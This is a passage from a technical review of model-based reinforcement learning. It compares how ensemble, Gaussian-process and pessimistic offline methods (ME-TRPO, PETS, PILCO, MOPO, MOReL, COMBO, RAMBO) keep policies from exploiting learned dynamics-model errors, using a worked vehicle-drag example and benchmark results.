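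3. Generate imagined rollouts. At every step, draw one of the $K$ networks at random, all with equal probability, and take its prediction as the next state.
4. Update the policy on these rollouts with TRPO.
5. After every five updates, calculate the policy's predicted return in each network separately, and find the share of networks in which the policy has improved:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat{J}_k(\pi_{\text{new}}) > \hat{J}_k(\pi_{\text{old}})\right].$$

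6. Continue from step 3 while this share is above 70%. If the policy keeps failing the test for 25 updates, return to step 1.

The ensemble therefore makes the imagined rollouts unpredictable wherever the networks disagree, and it also determines when to stop updating the policy and collect new data.

### Why an error has to be common

Suppose a policy must rely on an error for $n$ steps in a row to gain from it. If $m$ of the $K$ networks have the error, the chance that $n$ successive draws all select those networks is $(m/K)^n$. With five networks and three steps, this is 0.8% when one network has the error and 51% when four have it. If the program instead drew one network for the whole rollout, the policy would gain from an error in a single network in one rollout out of five, however many steps it took.

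Other errors pay off in a single step, and for these the policy gains the average of the networks' errors. Let each network's error in the predicted return have standard deviation $\sigma$, and let any two networks' errors have correlation $\rho$. The standard deviation of the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}} .$$

With independent errors, five networks reduce the standard deviation to $0.45\sigma$ and twenty to $0.22\sigma$. With a correlation of 0.5, five networks reduce it to $0.77\sigma$ and twenty to $0.72\sigma$, and no number of networks can bring it below $0.71\sigma$. When an optimiser picks the best of many equally good policies, the gap between the chosen policy's predicted and actual return is proportional to this standard deviation, so at a correlation of 0.5 even an infinite ensemble would remove less than a third of the gap.

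### The vehicle with two models

The drag example shows both the benefit and its limit. Let the ensemble have two members, the straight line from before and a quadratic curve fitted to the same records. The records contain no noise, so the quadratic recovers the real drag exactly. A rollout that draws one of the two at each step has an average drag of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.1v^2 + 0.1v - 0.0167\right).$$

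At a steady speed the throttle equals the drag, so the predicted reward $v - 5a$ becomes $0.75v - 0.25v^2 + 0.042$. This is highest at a speed of 1.5, which requires a throttle of 0.18. On the real vehicle, that throttle gives a speed of 1.34 and a reward of 0.44, compared with −1.84 for the policy trained on the straight line alone. The calculation ignores the fluctuations from switching between ensemble members, which move the speed by only about 0.08 around its average.

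The result depends on how many members share the error. The same calculation for larger ensembles gives:

| Share of linear members | Throttle chosen | Predicted reward | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 5.17 | −1.84 |

The stopping rule can improve on these figures. Suppose the policy starts with a low throttle and gradually raises it. Up to 0.1, both the line and the quadratic predict an improvement. Beyond that only the line does, so in the ensemble of two the share of models predicting an improvement drops to 50%, and updating stops close to the best real throttle. If four of five members are linear, the share drops only to 80% and updating continues.

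If both members are linear, the ensemble doesn't help. Least squares has only one solution for a given set of records, so the two lines are identical whatever values the fitting starts from. Fitting each line to a different random sample of the records wouldn't help much either, because any straight line fitted to drag at speeds between 0 and 1 has a slope below 0.2, and with any slope that low the predicted reward keeps rising up to full throttle.

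Neural networks are more flexible, but not necessarily beyond the data, where a ReLU network continues the last straight piece of its fit. If that piece covers the speeds from $1-w$ to 1, its best slope is $0.2 - 0.1w$, which is also below 0.2. The members of an ensemble of well-fitted ReLU networks would therefore predict different amounts of drag at high speed, but all would wrongly predict that full throttle is best.

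### The 2018 ablations

Kurutach and colleagues ran an ablation, varying the number of networks in the ensemble to see what it contributed. Their learning curves for simulated robots, with episodes of 100 or 200 steps, improved as the number rose from 1 to 5, 10 and 20. A single network had led to the failure on Swimmer described earlier.

They then compared six ways of producing the next imagined state from five networks:

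- the prediction of a network drawn at random at every step;
- a sample from a normal distribution fitted to the five predictions;
- the mean of the predictions;
- the median of the predictions;
- the prediction of one network, kept for the whole episode;
- the prediction of a single network throughout training.

Drawing a network at every step was the most robust choice across the robots. With the mean or the median, performance on HalfCheetah declined in the later rounds, a sign of overfitting to the model. When one network was kept for each episode, the policy could also overfit to one or more of the networks.

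The drag example agrees with the last of these results. If each rollout keeps one member, the average predicted reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(5a + 0.167) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{10a} - 5a\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{10a} + 0.083 .$$

The imaginary gain in half of the rollouts outweighs the fuel penalty in the other half. The predicted reward therefore rises with the throttle over the whole range, and the policy ends at full throttle.

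Ignoring the fluctuations amounts to using the mean, so the example doesn't explain why the mean did worse than random draws. The probable reason is that the mean, like the median, discards the disagreement between the networks, so the imagined rollout is smooth and repeatable even where their predictions are unreliable. Random draws scatter the imagined states there, and a gait that depends on one exact sequence of predictions stops working. Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature setting made their simulated game harder to exploit in much the same way.

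Kurutach and colleagues compared the ensemble rule with stopping by the policy's real performance, by its average return in the imagined rollouts, by the prediction of one network, and after a fixed 5 or 50 updates. Real performance was not the best criterion because it stopped the updates too cautiously, so the policy explored little and the next model had poorer data to learn from. A fixed number of updates worked well if the number happened to be right. The ensemble rule did well on all the robots. Kurutach and colleagues also count its lack of an extra setting to tune as an advantage, although the 70% threshold is itself a setting.

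The method needed a hundred times less data than model-free algorithms but more computation. On one graphics processor, a run took from about 10 hours for Swimmer to four and a half days for Ant, most of it spent training the ensemble.

### Averaging over a Gaussian process

PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen published seven years earlier, uses a whole distribution over models instead of a handful. Its dynamics model is a Gaussian process that predicts the change in state. PILCO carries a normal distribution over states forward in time rather than simulating individual rollouts. At each step it computes the mean and variance of the next state, accounting for uncertainty in both the input and the model, then uses moment matching, which replaces the true distribution with a normal one that has the same mean and variance. The formulas all have exact derivatives, so PILCO can follow the gradient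 of the expected cost directly.

When Deisenroth and Rasmussen kept the mean of the Gaussian process but discarded its variance, PILCO failed to learn the pendulum task in simulation. The early data contained no states near the upright position, so the predictions there were useless, and without the variance nothing marked them as unreliable. With the variance included, PILCO also learned to balance a simulated unicycle from about 20 trials, or roughly 30 seconds of experience, and the final controller succeeded in about 93% of 1,000 test runs.

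*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls PILCO the most data-efficient model-based method. The evidence for this comes from systems with a few state variables and short episodes.

### Trajectory sampling

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to neural networks and planning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their algorithm, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), differs from ME-TRPO in three ways. First, each of its five networks predicts a normal distribution for the next state instead of a single value. Second, each network trains on its own bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement from the original dataset and is the same size, so it leaves out about 37% of the transitions. Third, PETS has no trained policy. At every real step, it uses the cross-entropy method to search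 for a sequence of actions, scoring each sequence by the average reward of 20 simulated copies of the system, called particles.

Chua and colleagues tested two ways of moving the particles forward. In TS1, each particle draws a new network at every step, as in ME-TRPO. In TS∞, each particle keeps one network to the end. They argue that TS∞ represents ignorance more faithfully, because the real dynamics are unknown but do not change from step to step. TS∞ also separates the two kinds of uncertainty, since the spread among particles with the same network comes from chance and the spread between the averages of different networks comes from ignorance.

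On four simulated tasks, the choice between such methods made only a minor difference, and the type of model mattered more. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best overall, followed by single probabilistic networks, ensembles of deterministic networks and single deterministic networks. On HalfCheetah, PETS needed about an eighth as much data as soft actor-critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), both model-free algorithms.

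It is surprising that one probabilistic network does as well as several deterministic ones, because MuJoCo's dynamics are deterministic and these tasks have little real randomness for the network's variance to represent. Random variation in the predicted states may help the agent even when it doesn't reflect uncertainty about the dynamics.

### Adapting to each member

A policy that has to do well in every member of an ensemble may end up too cautious. Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization*, proposed MB-MPO, which trains a policy that can adapt quickly to any member. The program takes one gradient step of size $\alpha$ in member $k$ and judges the policy by its return in that member afterwards:

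$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{J}_k\!\left(\theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta \hat{J}_k(\theta)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The policy before adaptation mainly has to learn what the members agree on, and the gradient step deals with the rest. In a simple navigation task, the adaptation step changed the policy most in the states where the members disagreed most.

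Clavera and colleagues tested this by corrupting five models of HalfCheetah. They added noise and a bias to every prediction, drawing a new bias for each model in every round. With a maximum bias of 0.5 or 1.0, ME-TRPO failed to learn, while MB-MPO still learned to run forward. They describe ME-TRPO as MB-MPO with no adaptation ($\alpha = 0$), but strictly, that case keeps one model for each rollout, a variant Kurutach and colleagues had found easier to exploit. The test with corrupted models is fairer because it uses ME-TRPO itself.

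### Later benchmarks

The strongest check on these claims is *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which ran ten model-based algorithms on 18 simulated tasks, with 200,000 real steps, four random seeds and a separate search for the best settings of each algorithm. PETS tied with another algorithm, SLBO, for the best mean rank, 4.0 out of 10. MB-MPO averaged 4.7, ME-TRPO 5.7 and PILCO 9.5. PILCO could not run on several of the larger tasks, and on a simple reaching task it took 120 hours, while ME-TRPO took under five.

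How much data ME-TRPO saves also depends on which model-free method it is compared with. On HalfCheetah, ME-TRPO had a return of 2,284 after 200,000 steps, while PPO and model-free TRPO, both among the baselines in the 2018 paper, were still close to zero. But the newer soft actor-critic reached 4,001 in the same number of steps. The benchmark describes model-based and model-free methods as almost evenly matched at 200,000 steps, so the factor of 100 does not hold against stronger model-free methods.

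More data didn't close the gap. After a million steps on HalfCheetah, soft actor-critic had a return of 6,096 and ME-TRPO had 2,673. On Walker2d, ME-TRPO's return fell from −1,609 at 200,000 steps to −2,947 at a million, below a random agent's −2,457. A planner using the real dynamics scored 7,720 on the same task, so a better model would have allowed much better control. The benchmark's walking tasks lasted 1,000 steps, up to ten times as long as in the 2018 experiments. According to the benchmark paper, ME-TRPO and similar algorithms are inefficient over long horizons because errors compound.

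ME-TRPO was also sensitive to noise. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the observations on HalfCheetah lowered its score from 2,284 to 410. PETS's score fell less, from 2,795 to 1,879, probably because PETS plans again after every real step.

One comparison in the benchmark comes close to isolating the ensemble. Random shooting samples action sequences and executes the first action of the best one. The benchmark ran it with an ordinary learned model and with the probabilistic ensemble from PETS, leaving the planner unchanged:

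| Task | Ordinary model | Probabilistic ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200 | 195 |
| Acrobot | −5 | −72 |
| HalfCheetah | 421 | 967 |
| Walker2d | −2,060 | 313 |
| Mean rank on 18 tasks | 5.2 | 4.8 |

The ensemble helped on robots with many joints but not on the two easy tasks. Random shooting ranked above ME-TRPO even with an ordinary model, so how an algorithm uses its models can matter more than how many it has.

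### A fixed unknown turned into noise

Drawing a new member at every step is theoretically flawed because it treats fixed dynamics as if they changed at random. Suppose the members disagree only about a constant push on the vehicle, and their estimates differ from the average by about 0.1 per step. A rollout that keeps one member is off by 0.1 × 100 = 10 after 100 steps. If it switches members at random at every step, most of the deviations cancel, and the typical total is 0.1 × √100 = 1. Switching therefore understates how far the real trajectory may drift from the prediction. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge the same weakness in PILCO, which also treats model uncertainty much like independent noise, but they add that moment matching is usually conservative.

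The added noise is also a problem. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) trained a probabilistic ensemble on a one-dimensional random walk and simulated it by drawing a new member at each step. The simulated walks varied much more than the real ones, so an agent trained on them would prepare for randomness that the real walk does not have.

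Their remedy, called Infoprop, separates the two parts of the spread. In the earlier example of two models that predict speeds of 10 and 14 metres per second, a random draw has a variance of 5, made up of 1 from chance and 4 from ignorance. Infoprop first combines the members into one estimate, here a mean of 12 and a variance of 1. It then treats the random draw as a noisy measurement of the real next state, and moves from the mean towards the draw by the fraction

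$$\frac{\text{chance}}{\text{chance} + \text{ignorance}} = \frac{1}{1+4} = 0.2 .$$

A draw of 14 therefore becomes a state near 12.4, with a remaining variance of 0.8. Over many draws the variance is 1, which is the part due to chance.

This removes the scatter that ME-TRPO relied on for protection. If both members are wrong, a policy can exploit the combined estimate of 12 as easily as any other mean. Infoprop therefore also measures how much information each step loses to disagreement between members, and ends the rollout when the loss at a single step or the running total is too large.

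Switching ensemble members at every step is theoretically wrong, but it can be safer for a policy optimiser. In the drag example, keeping one member per rollout represents the uncertainty correctly but leads to full throttle. Switching at every step leads to a throttle of 0.18, because it keeps the line's error from building up uninterrupted over a whole rollout. Ni and colleagues nevertheless keep one member per rollout in NEUBAY, their offline method, and rely on other features to control exploitation.

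### An average is not a lower bound

All of the methods so far maximise an average over models, and a high average can hide a disastrous prediction from one of them. In the drag example, using one member per rollout gives a predicted average reward of 1.66 at full throttle, the mean of 5.17 from the line and −1.84 from the quadratic. Full throttle does maximise expected reward if each member is given an even chance of being right. Judging each throttle by the lower of its two predicted rewards would instead select 0.1, the best throttle in the real system.

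PILCO's cost function shows how averaging over predictions can favor uncertainty. The cost is $1 - \exp(-d^2/\sigma_c^2)$, where $d$ is the distance from the target and $\sigma_c$ sets the width of the target area. With a width of 1, a prediction exactly at the target has a cost of 0 if it is certain, but an expected cost of 0.42 if its standard deviation is 1, so uncertainty makes a policy look worse. For a prediction centered three widths away, the cost is 0.9999 if it is certain, but the expected cost is only 0.88 if its standard deviation is 2, because the system then has some chance of being near the target. A policy can therefore lower its expected cost far from the target by making the outcome less predictable. This encourages exploration, which helps only if the agent can collect new data.

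A strong optimiser can also defeat an ensemble outright, as Boney and colleagues' gradient-based planner did on HalfCheetah.

### One model and a smoother value function

*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) questions whether ensembles work by representing ignorance. Its experiments use MBPO, Janner, Fu and colleagues' algorithm from *When to Trust Your Model*, which trains a value function on short rollouts that start from real states. On Humanoid, an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks gave much better policies than a single deterministic network. Their mean squared prediction errors were similar, so better predictions can't explain the difference.

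The paper's explanation concerns the value function. If a model predicts $\hat{s}'$ when the real next state is $s'$, the resulting error in value is at most

$$|V(\hat{s}') - V(s')| \le L\,\lVert \hat{s}' - s' \rVert ,$$

where $L$ is the sensitivity of the value function to changes in the state. An ensemble scatters the predicted states, and training on scattered states smooths the value function, which lowers $L$. The measurements on Humanoid fitted this account, as the value functions trained with the ensemble had a much smaller $L$ and smaller errors in value.

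If smoothing is what matters, one model should be enough when training smooths the value function directly. The paper's main method finds the small change to the state that most alters the estimated value, then penalises the resulting change in value. With a single deterministic network, this method matched or beat the probabilistic ensemble on five walking tasks, averaged over eight random seeds. On Humanoid, it reached the ensemble's final performance with about 60% of the real data. On Walker2d, it took 45 hours, compared with 60 for the ensemble.

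Making random changes to the state, instead of the worst-case change, improved the policy only slightly. Limiting the sensitivity everywhere, rather than only near the predicted states, did little for the three hardest robots. A single network without smoothing was still clearly worse than the ensemble.

This is good evidence that online training with short rollouts does not need an ensemble, but weaker evidence when data is scarce and fixed. Smoothing keeps a small prediction error from causing a large error in value, but outside the data the prediction error itself can be large, as in the drag example. With a single network, there is also no disagreement between models to help detect these regions. The paper lists this as a limitation because many methods of estimating uncertainty rely on an ensemble.

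Dropout offers a compromise because it switches off randomly chosen units on each pass through a network, so a single network can give many different predictions. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combined dropout with trajectory sampling. Its algorithm learned to balance a pendulum in three episodes, compared with four for PETS and 58 for MBPO. On a task with a seven-jointed arm, it needed 39% fewer episodes than PETS. These figures are averages over only three runs.

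### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

Ensembles are still widely used. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) presents them as a source of uncertainty estimates, with MBPO and PETS as examples. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains a pool of 100 models on the offline data, far more than the five networks of 2018. It draws a smaller active ensemble from the pool to generate rollouts and maintains weights for how plausible each member is.

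Frauenknecht and colleagues recently described a small one-wheeled robot, the Mini Wheelbot, that learned to race inside a probabilistic ensemble with Infoprop. After 11 minutes of real experience, its policy was substantially better than a conventional model predictive controller. The experiment shows that an ensemble can support learning from little data on unstable hardware, but not that random draws alone would have been enough, because Infoprop removes most of their scatter and cuts off uncertain rollouts.

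*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with several agents learning from a fixed dataset, averages the predictions of its $K$ networks instead of drawing one at random. In the 2018 ablations, policies could still exploit the model when predictions were averaged, but this method also estimates uncertainty from how far the networks' predictions differ.

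## Penalising or forbidding uncertain regions

An offline learner gets no new data to correct its model, so most offline methods are pessimistic, meaning that they discourage the policy from going where the model is uncertain. They can do this by lowering the reward or the value estimates, ending the rollout, or making the model predict worse outcomes.

### A charge for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a charge from the reward and train the policy on what is left:

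$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's error at a state and action, and the coefficient $\lambda$ scales the penalty. It leaves the learned dynamics unchanged, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy.

The argument for the charge starts from the recursion behind the simulation lemma. Unrolling it along a rollout in the model gives the exact gap between predicted and real return:

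$$\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P},\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1} G(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat{P}}[V^\pi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[V^\pi(s')].$$

$G$ is the amount by which the predicted next state is better than the real one, judged by the policy's real values. The sum runs over the states that the policy visits in the model, and the program can generate as many of those as it likes. Nobody can compute $G$ itself, because it depends on the real dynamics. But if values are bounded, $|G|$ is at most some constant $c$ times the model's error. Suppose that $u$ is never smaller than that error. Setting $\lambda = \gamma c$ then gives

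$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P},\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right],$$

so the penalised return is a lower bound on the real one. An optimiser that pushes up a lower bound cannot profit from the model's errors.

MOPO can still miss good policies. Write $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ for the discounted sum of $u$ along a policy's rollouts. The penalty lowers the policy's predicted return by $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the model may already have underestimated the real return by up to the same amount. The policy that MOPO selects is therefore guaranteed a real return of at least $J(\pi) - 2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$. For the policy that collected the data, $\epsilon_u$ should be small, so MOPO should do at least about as well as that policy. However, even a small $u$ can permit a large loss. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount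 factor of 0.99 and model errors measured in total variation, the theory sets $\lambda$ at 99. If $u$ averages 0.001 per step under the data-collecting policy, the guarantee allows MOPO's return to be about 20 lower than that policy's, on a scale where the maximum return is 100.

The practical algorithm departs from the theory at the most important point, the choice of $u$. Each network in the ensemble predicts a normal distribution for the next state and reward, and $u$ is the largest spread that any member predicts. This spread is a member's estimate of the noise, not a measure of disagreement between members, and nothing in the training makes it grow outside the data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their $u$ has no guarantee and tune $\lambda$ by hand.

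MOPO's results in 2020 were good but uneven. Its average normalised score on the twelve D4RL datasets for the walking robots was 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, the unpenalised algorithm it modifies. The penalty helped on eleven of the twelve datasets. It appeared to hurt on the medium-expert data for Hopper, where MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0, although MBPO's score varied widely between runs. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, scored 111.9 on the same data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) states more generally that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance that is present in its data.

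MOPO outperformed MBPO on a task that could not be solved by imitating the data. Yu and colleagues took records of a HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it had to jump. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MBPO scored 2,971 and MOPO scored 4,017, so the penalty had not confined MOPO's policy to the behaviour in the data.

### The vehicle with a penalty

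In the drag example, suppose the policy plans in the straight-line model, and let $u$ be the difference between that model's one-step prediction and the quadratic model's. At a predicted steady speed $v$ above 0.79, $u$ is $0.1v^2 - 0.1v + 0.0167$ and the unpenalised reward is $0.5v + 0.083$. After subtracting a penalty of $\lambda u$, the reward is highest at $v = 0.5 + 2.5/\lambda$, as long as that speed is between 0.79 and the straight-line model's top speed of 10.2.

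| $\lambda$ | Throttle chosen | Penalised prediction | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.17 | −1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.59 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A coefficient $\lambda$ of 1 prevents the worst of the damage, and a coefficient of 5 comes within 0.004 of the best possible reward. Beyond the recorded speeds, the penalised prediction becomes a true lower bound when $\lambda$ reaches about 5.2. Larger coefficients reduce the reward only slightly here, because the two models agree exactly at a speed of 0.79, so a decent policy remains unpenalised however large $\lambda$ is.

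The example favours the method because the quadratic happens to be the real law, so $u$ equals the model's error. If the second model were another straight line fitted to the same records, $u$ would be zero everywhere and no coefficient would help.

### A state with no exit

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, worked on the same problem at the same time and chose a prohibition instead of a price. Their program trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

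$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\, \lVert \hat{f}_i(s,a) - \hat{f}_j(s,a) \rVert .$$

A state-action pair counts as unknown if the networks' disagreement about it exceeds a threshold. Choosing an unknown pair moves the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a penalty of $\kappa$ at every step. The construction resembles Kearns and Singh's reduced model, but uses disagreement between networks instead of visit counts. Because neural networks can generalise, a state may count as known even if it never occurred in the data.

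Let $\alpha$ be the largest model error among the known pairs. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in this pessimistic model exceeds its real return by at most the simulation lemma's bound for an error of $\alpha$, plus a term for mistakes about the starting state. The model can also understate the best policy's return because it forbids unknown regions, and the loss from this depends on how soon that policy would enter one. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this loss is at most 73 if the policy enters after 100 steps, and 1.3 if it enters after 500.

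The paper compares its method with the same optimiser running in a learned model without safeguards. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the unprotected policy improved at first, then quickly got worse after a few hundred updates. With HALT, the real return rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic model never went far above it. In the paper's extended version, the method's average D4RL score was 64.4, against 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading model-free method.

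The guarantee fails if the detector misses a model error. If all four networks share a mistake, the detector counts the pair as known and $\alpha$ is large. A threshold also lets the optimiser settle at the edge of the permitted region. In the drag example, with disagreement measured against the quadratic, a threshold of 0.1 leads to a throttle of 0.14 and a real reward of 0.49, while a threshold of 0.5 leads to a throttle of 0.26 and a real reward of 0.31. In both cases the policy drives as fast as the rule permits, and the permitted predictions are least accurate at that speed.

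Yu and colleagues consider their softer penalty an advantage because a policy can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, whereas it cannot leave HALT. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a hard limit. It ends rollouts in uncertain regions, but gives the terminal state zero reward instead of a large negative one. This deters a policy only if continuing would have earned positive reward.

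### Lower values instead of lower rewards

Within a year, a team that included people from both projects had come to doubt the uncertainty estimates. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, do without them. Their algorithm trains a value function on a mixture of recorded and imagined transitions. It adds a term that pushes values down at the states and actions of model rollouts and up at those in the dataset. With a finite number of states and actions, each update amounts to

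$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \text{usual target} - \beta\, \frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the policy's rollouts spent at the pair, $d$ its share of the dataset and $d_f$ its share of the training mixture. Suppose that half of each batch is real and the other half comes from the policy's own rollouts. A pair that never occurs in the data then loses $2\beta$, a pair equally common in both loses nothing, and a recorded pair that the policy avoids gains $2\beta$.

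The deduction thus measures how far the policy has moved from the data, not how large the model's error is. An unfamiliar pair that the model predicts perfectly receives the same deduction as one it predicts badly. COMBO guarantees that its estimate of the average value at the starting states is a lower bound on the true average when $\beta$ is large enough, but the required $\beta$ may be quite large.

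In 2021 COMBO had the best score on nine of the twelve D4RL walking datasets. In a harder test, the methods had to learn to close a door using data from robot arms rewarded for opening it. COMBO succeeded in 98% of attempts, MOPO in 66% and MOReL in 43%. COMBO is also one of the few methods here with a rule for choosing its settings offline. The rule selects, from a short list, the setting with the lowest average value on imagined pairs relative to recorded ones. A larger $\beta$ lowers that quantity by design, so the rule would tend to select more cautious settings.

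### Training against the worst plausible model

The data leave many models possible, and a more direct form of pessimism looks for the policy that does best in the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\hat{P} \in \mathcal{M}} \hat{J}(\pi).$$

This is a maximin problem, a game in which one player picks the policy and an adversary picks the model. The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains the models that stay close to the fitted one on average over the dataset. If the real dynamics are in the set, a policy's worst-case return can't exceed its real return. The closeness condition applies only where there are data, so the adversary can choose any dynamics elsewhere. Ni and colleagues interpret ordinary uncertainty penalties as a softened version of this problem.

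Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turned the game into a practical algorithm. It first fits an ensemble in the usual way. Then it alternates between improving the policy on short rollouts and retraining the model to minimise

$$c\,\hat{V}^\pi - \mathbb{E}_D\left[\log \hat{P}(s', r \mid s, a)\right].$$

The first term lowers the policy's value in the model by making a next state less likely when it is better than the value function predicted and more likely when it is worse. The second term rewards accuracy on the recorded transitions. With a small weight $c$ (0.0003 in the experiments), the model stays accurate on those transitions, while its predictions elsewhere shift toward outcomes that are worse for the policy. The algorithm does not need to estimate uncertainty.

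Rigter and colleagues compared the methods in 2022 on the walking tasks and on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches the goal of a maze. Averaging their totals over the datasets gives these normalised scores:

| Method | Walking, 12 datasets | Mazes, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 25.1 | 20.0 |
| MOPO | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| CQL (model-free) | 64.0 | 50.6 |
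| COMBO | 64.1 | 22.9 |
| MOReL | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| RAMBO with $c = 0$ | 57.9 | 7.6 |
| RAMBO | 68.9 | 11.2 |

The adversary added 11 points on the walking tasks. Without it, RAMBO had no explicit pessimism but still beat MOPO by 23 points, so much of the difference between published methods must come from other design choices. On some datasets the best setting of $c$ was zero. Rigter and colleagues had picked the best of three settings by real performance. When they instead used a rule that needed no real tests, the walking average fell to 65.5.

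Every model-based method failed in the mazes. Rigter and colleagues suggest that the policies are too aggressive and run into walls. If so, the pessimism did not target the model errors that led to these collisions.

The RAMBO paper also compares the method with COMBO on a toy problem with a single decision. COMBO's deductions created separate peaks in the value function from the start, and the policy could get stuck on a poor one. RAMBO begins with an optimistic model and gradually makes it more pessimistic, so its policy was less likely to get stuck. Its average reward was 1.49, compared with 1.41 for COMBO.

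The adversary can instead choose among existing models. *REAL Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, 2022) trains a second network to pick, at every step, the ensemble member that will most reduce the policy's performance. If that network chooses at random, the method reduces to ordinary sampling from an ensemble. On small online tasks such as Cartpole, the resulting policies did better than policies trained as if the learned dynamics were correct. The adversary is limited to the dynamics its ensemble members predict, and the ensemble had only three members.

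Planning for the single worst model can be too pessimistic, especially in a large ensemble, where one member is likely to be badly wrong. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) therefore average over the $k$ members that predict the lowest values $q_i$, with weights proportional to $e^{-q_i/\tau}$. Suppose three members predict values of 10, 12 and 20. With $k = 2$ and $\tau = 2$, the weights on the lower two are 0.73 and 0.27, and the estimate is 10.5, compared with 10 for the worst case and 14 for the plain mean of all three. Lin and colleagues prove that a larger $k$ never makes the estimate more pessimistic, so users can adjust the pessimism gradually. They report leading results on D4RL and on tasks with random dynamics, using fixed settings.

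### Does the penalty track the error?

MOPO and MOReL depend on an estimate of where the model is wrong. COMBO tested MOPO's estimate, $u$, on the jumping task and on a similar task with a four-legged robot. A straight line fitted to relate $u$ to the true error predicted that error poorly.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made a more thorough comparison. Their first test applied models trained on one D4RL dataset to the others for the same robot. The second reproduced the shift that model-based training itself causes. They trained policies in the model without any penalty, kept those whose return the model overestimated most, and recorded their rollouts. Then they loaded each imagined state and action into MuJoCo to see what would really have happened next. The rank correlations between penalty and squared error,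 where 1 means a perfect ordering, were:

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the pooled variance given earlier, which combines chance and ignorance. It did slightly better than the two well-known penalties. On HalfCheetah, all three became much less reliable against policies that had learned to exploit the model, which are the policies they are meant to guard against. The linear correlations between penalty and error in that test were only 0.42 to 0.55 across the two robots, so the penalties were better at ranking errors than at estimating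 their size.

Lu and colleagues also found that the penalties track the model's errors more closely than distance from the data. They compared imagined steps from the tenth with the largest errors against ordinary steps, and the ensemble standard deviation was higher for the high-error step 90% of the time. The figure was 79% when they instead used the tenth farthest from the nearest recorded pair. A penalty can therefore let a policy use unfamiliar states that the model predicts well, which is an advantage over COMBO's deduction if the model is in fact accurate where the penalty is low.

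Disagreement among models can rank prediction errors well while greatly understating their size. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes RWM-U, which trains policies for real robots with a MOPO-style penalty on the disagreement among five predictors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, November 2026) tested the released RWM-U model on 20 independent stretches of data from a four-legged robot. Over 100-step rollouts, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, but the errors were far larger than the disagreement implied. With a well-calibrated normal distribution, 68% of errors fall within one standard deviation. Only 16% did after one step, and 4.6% over 100 steps.

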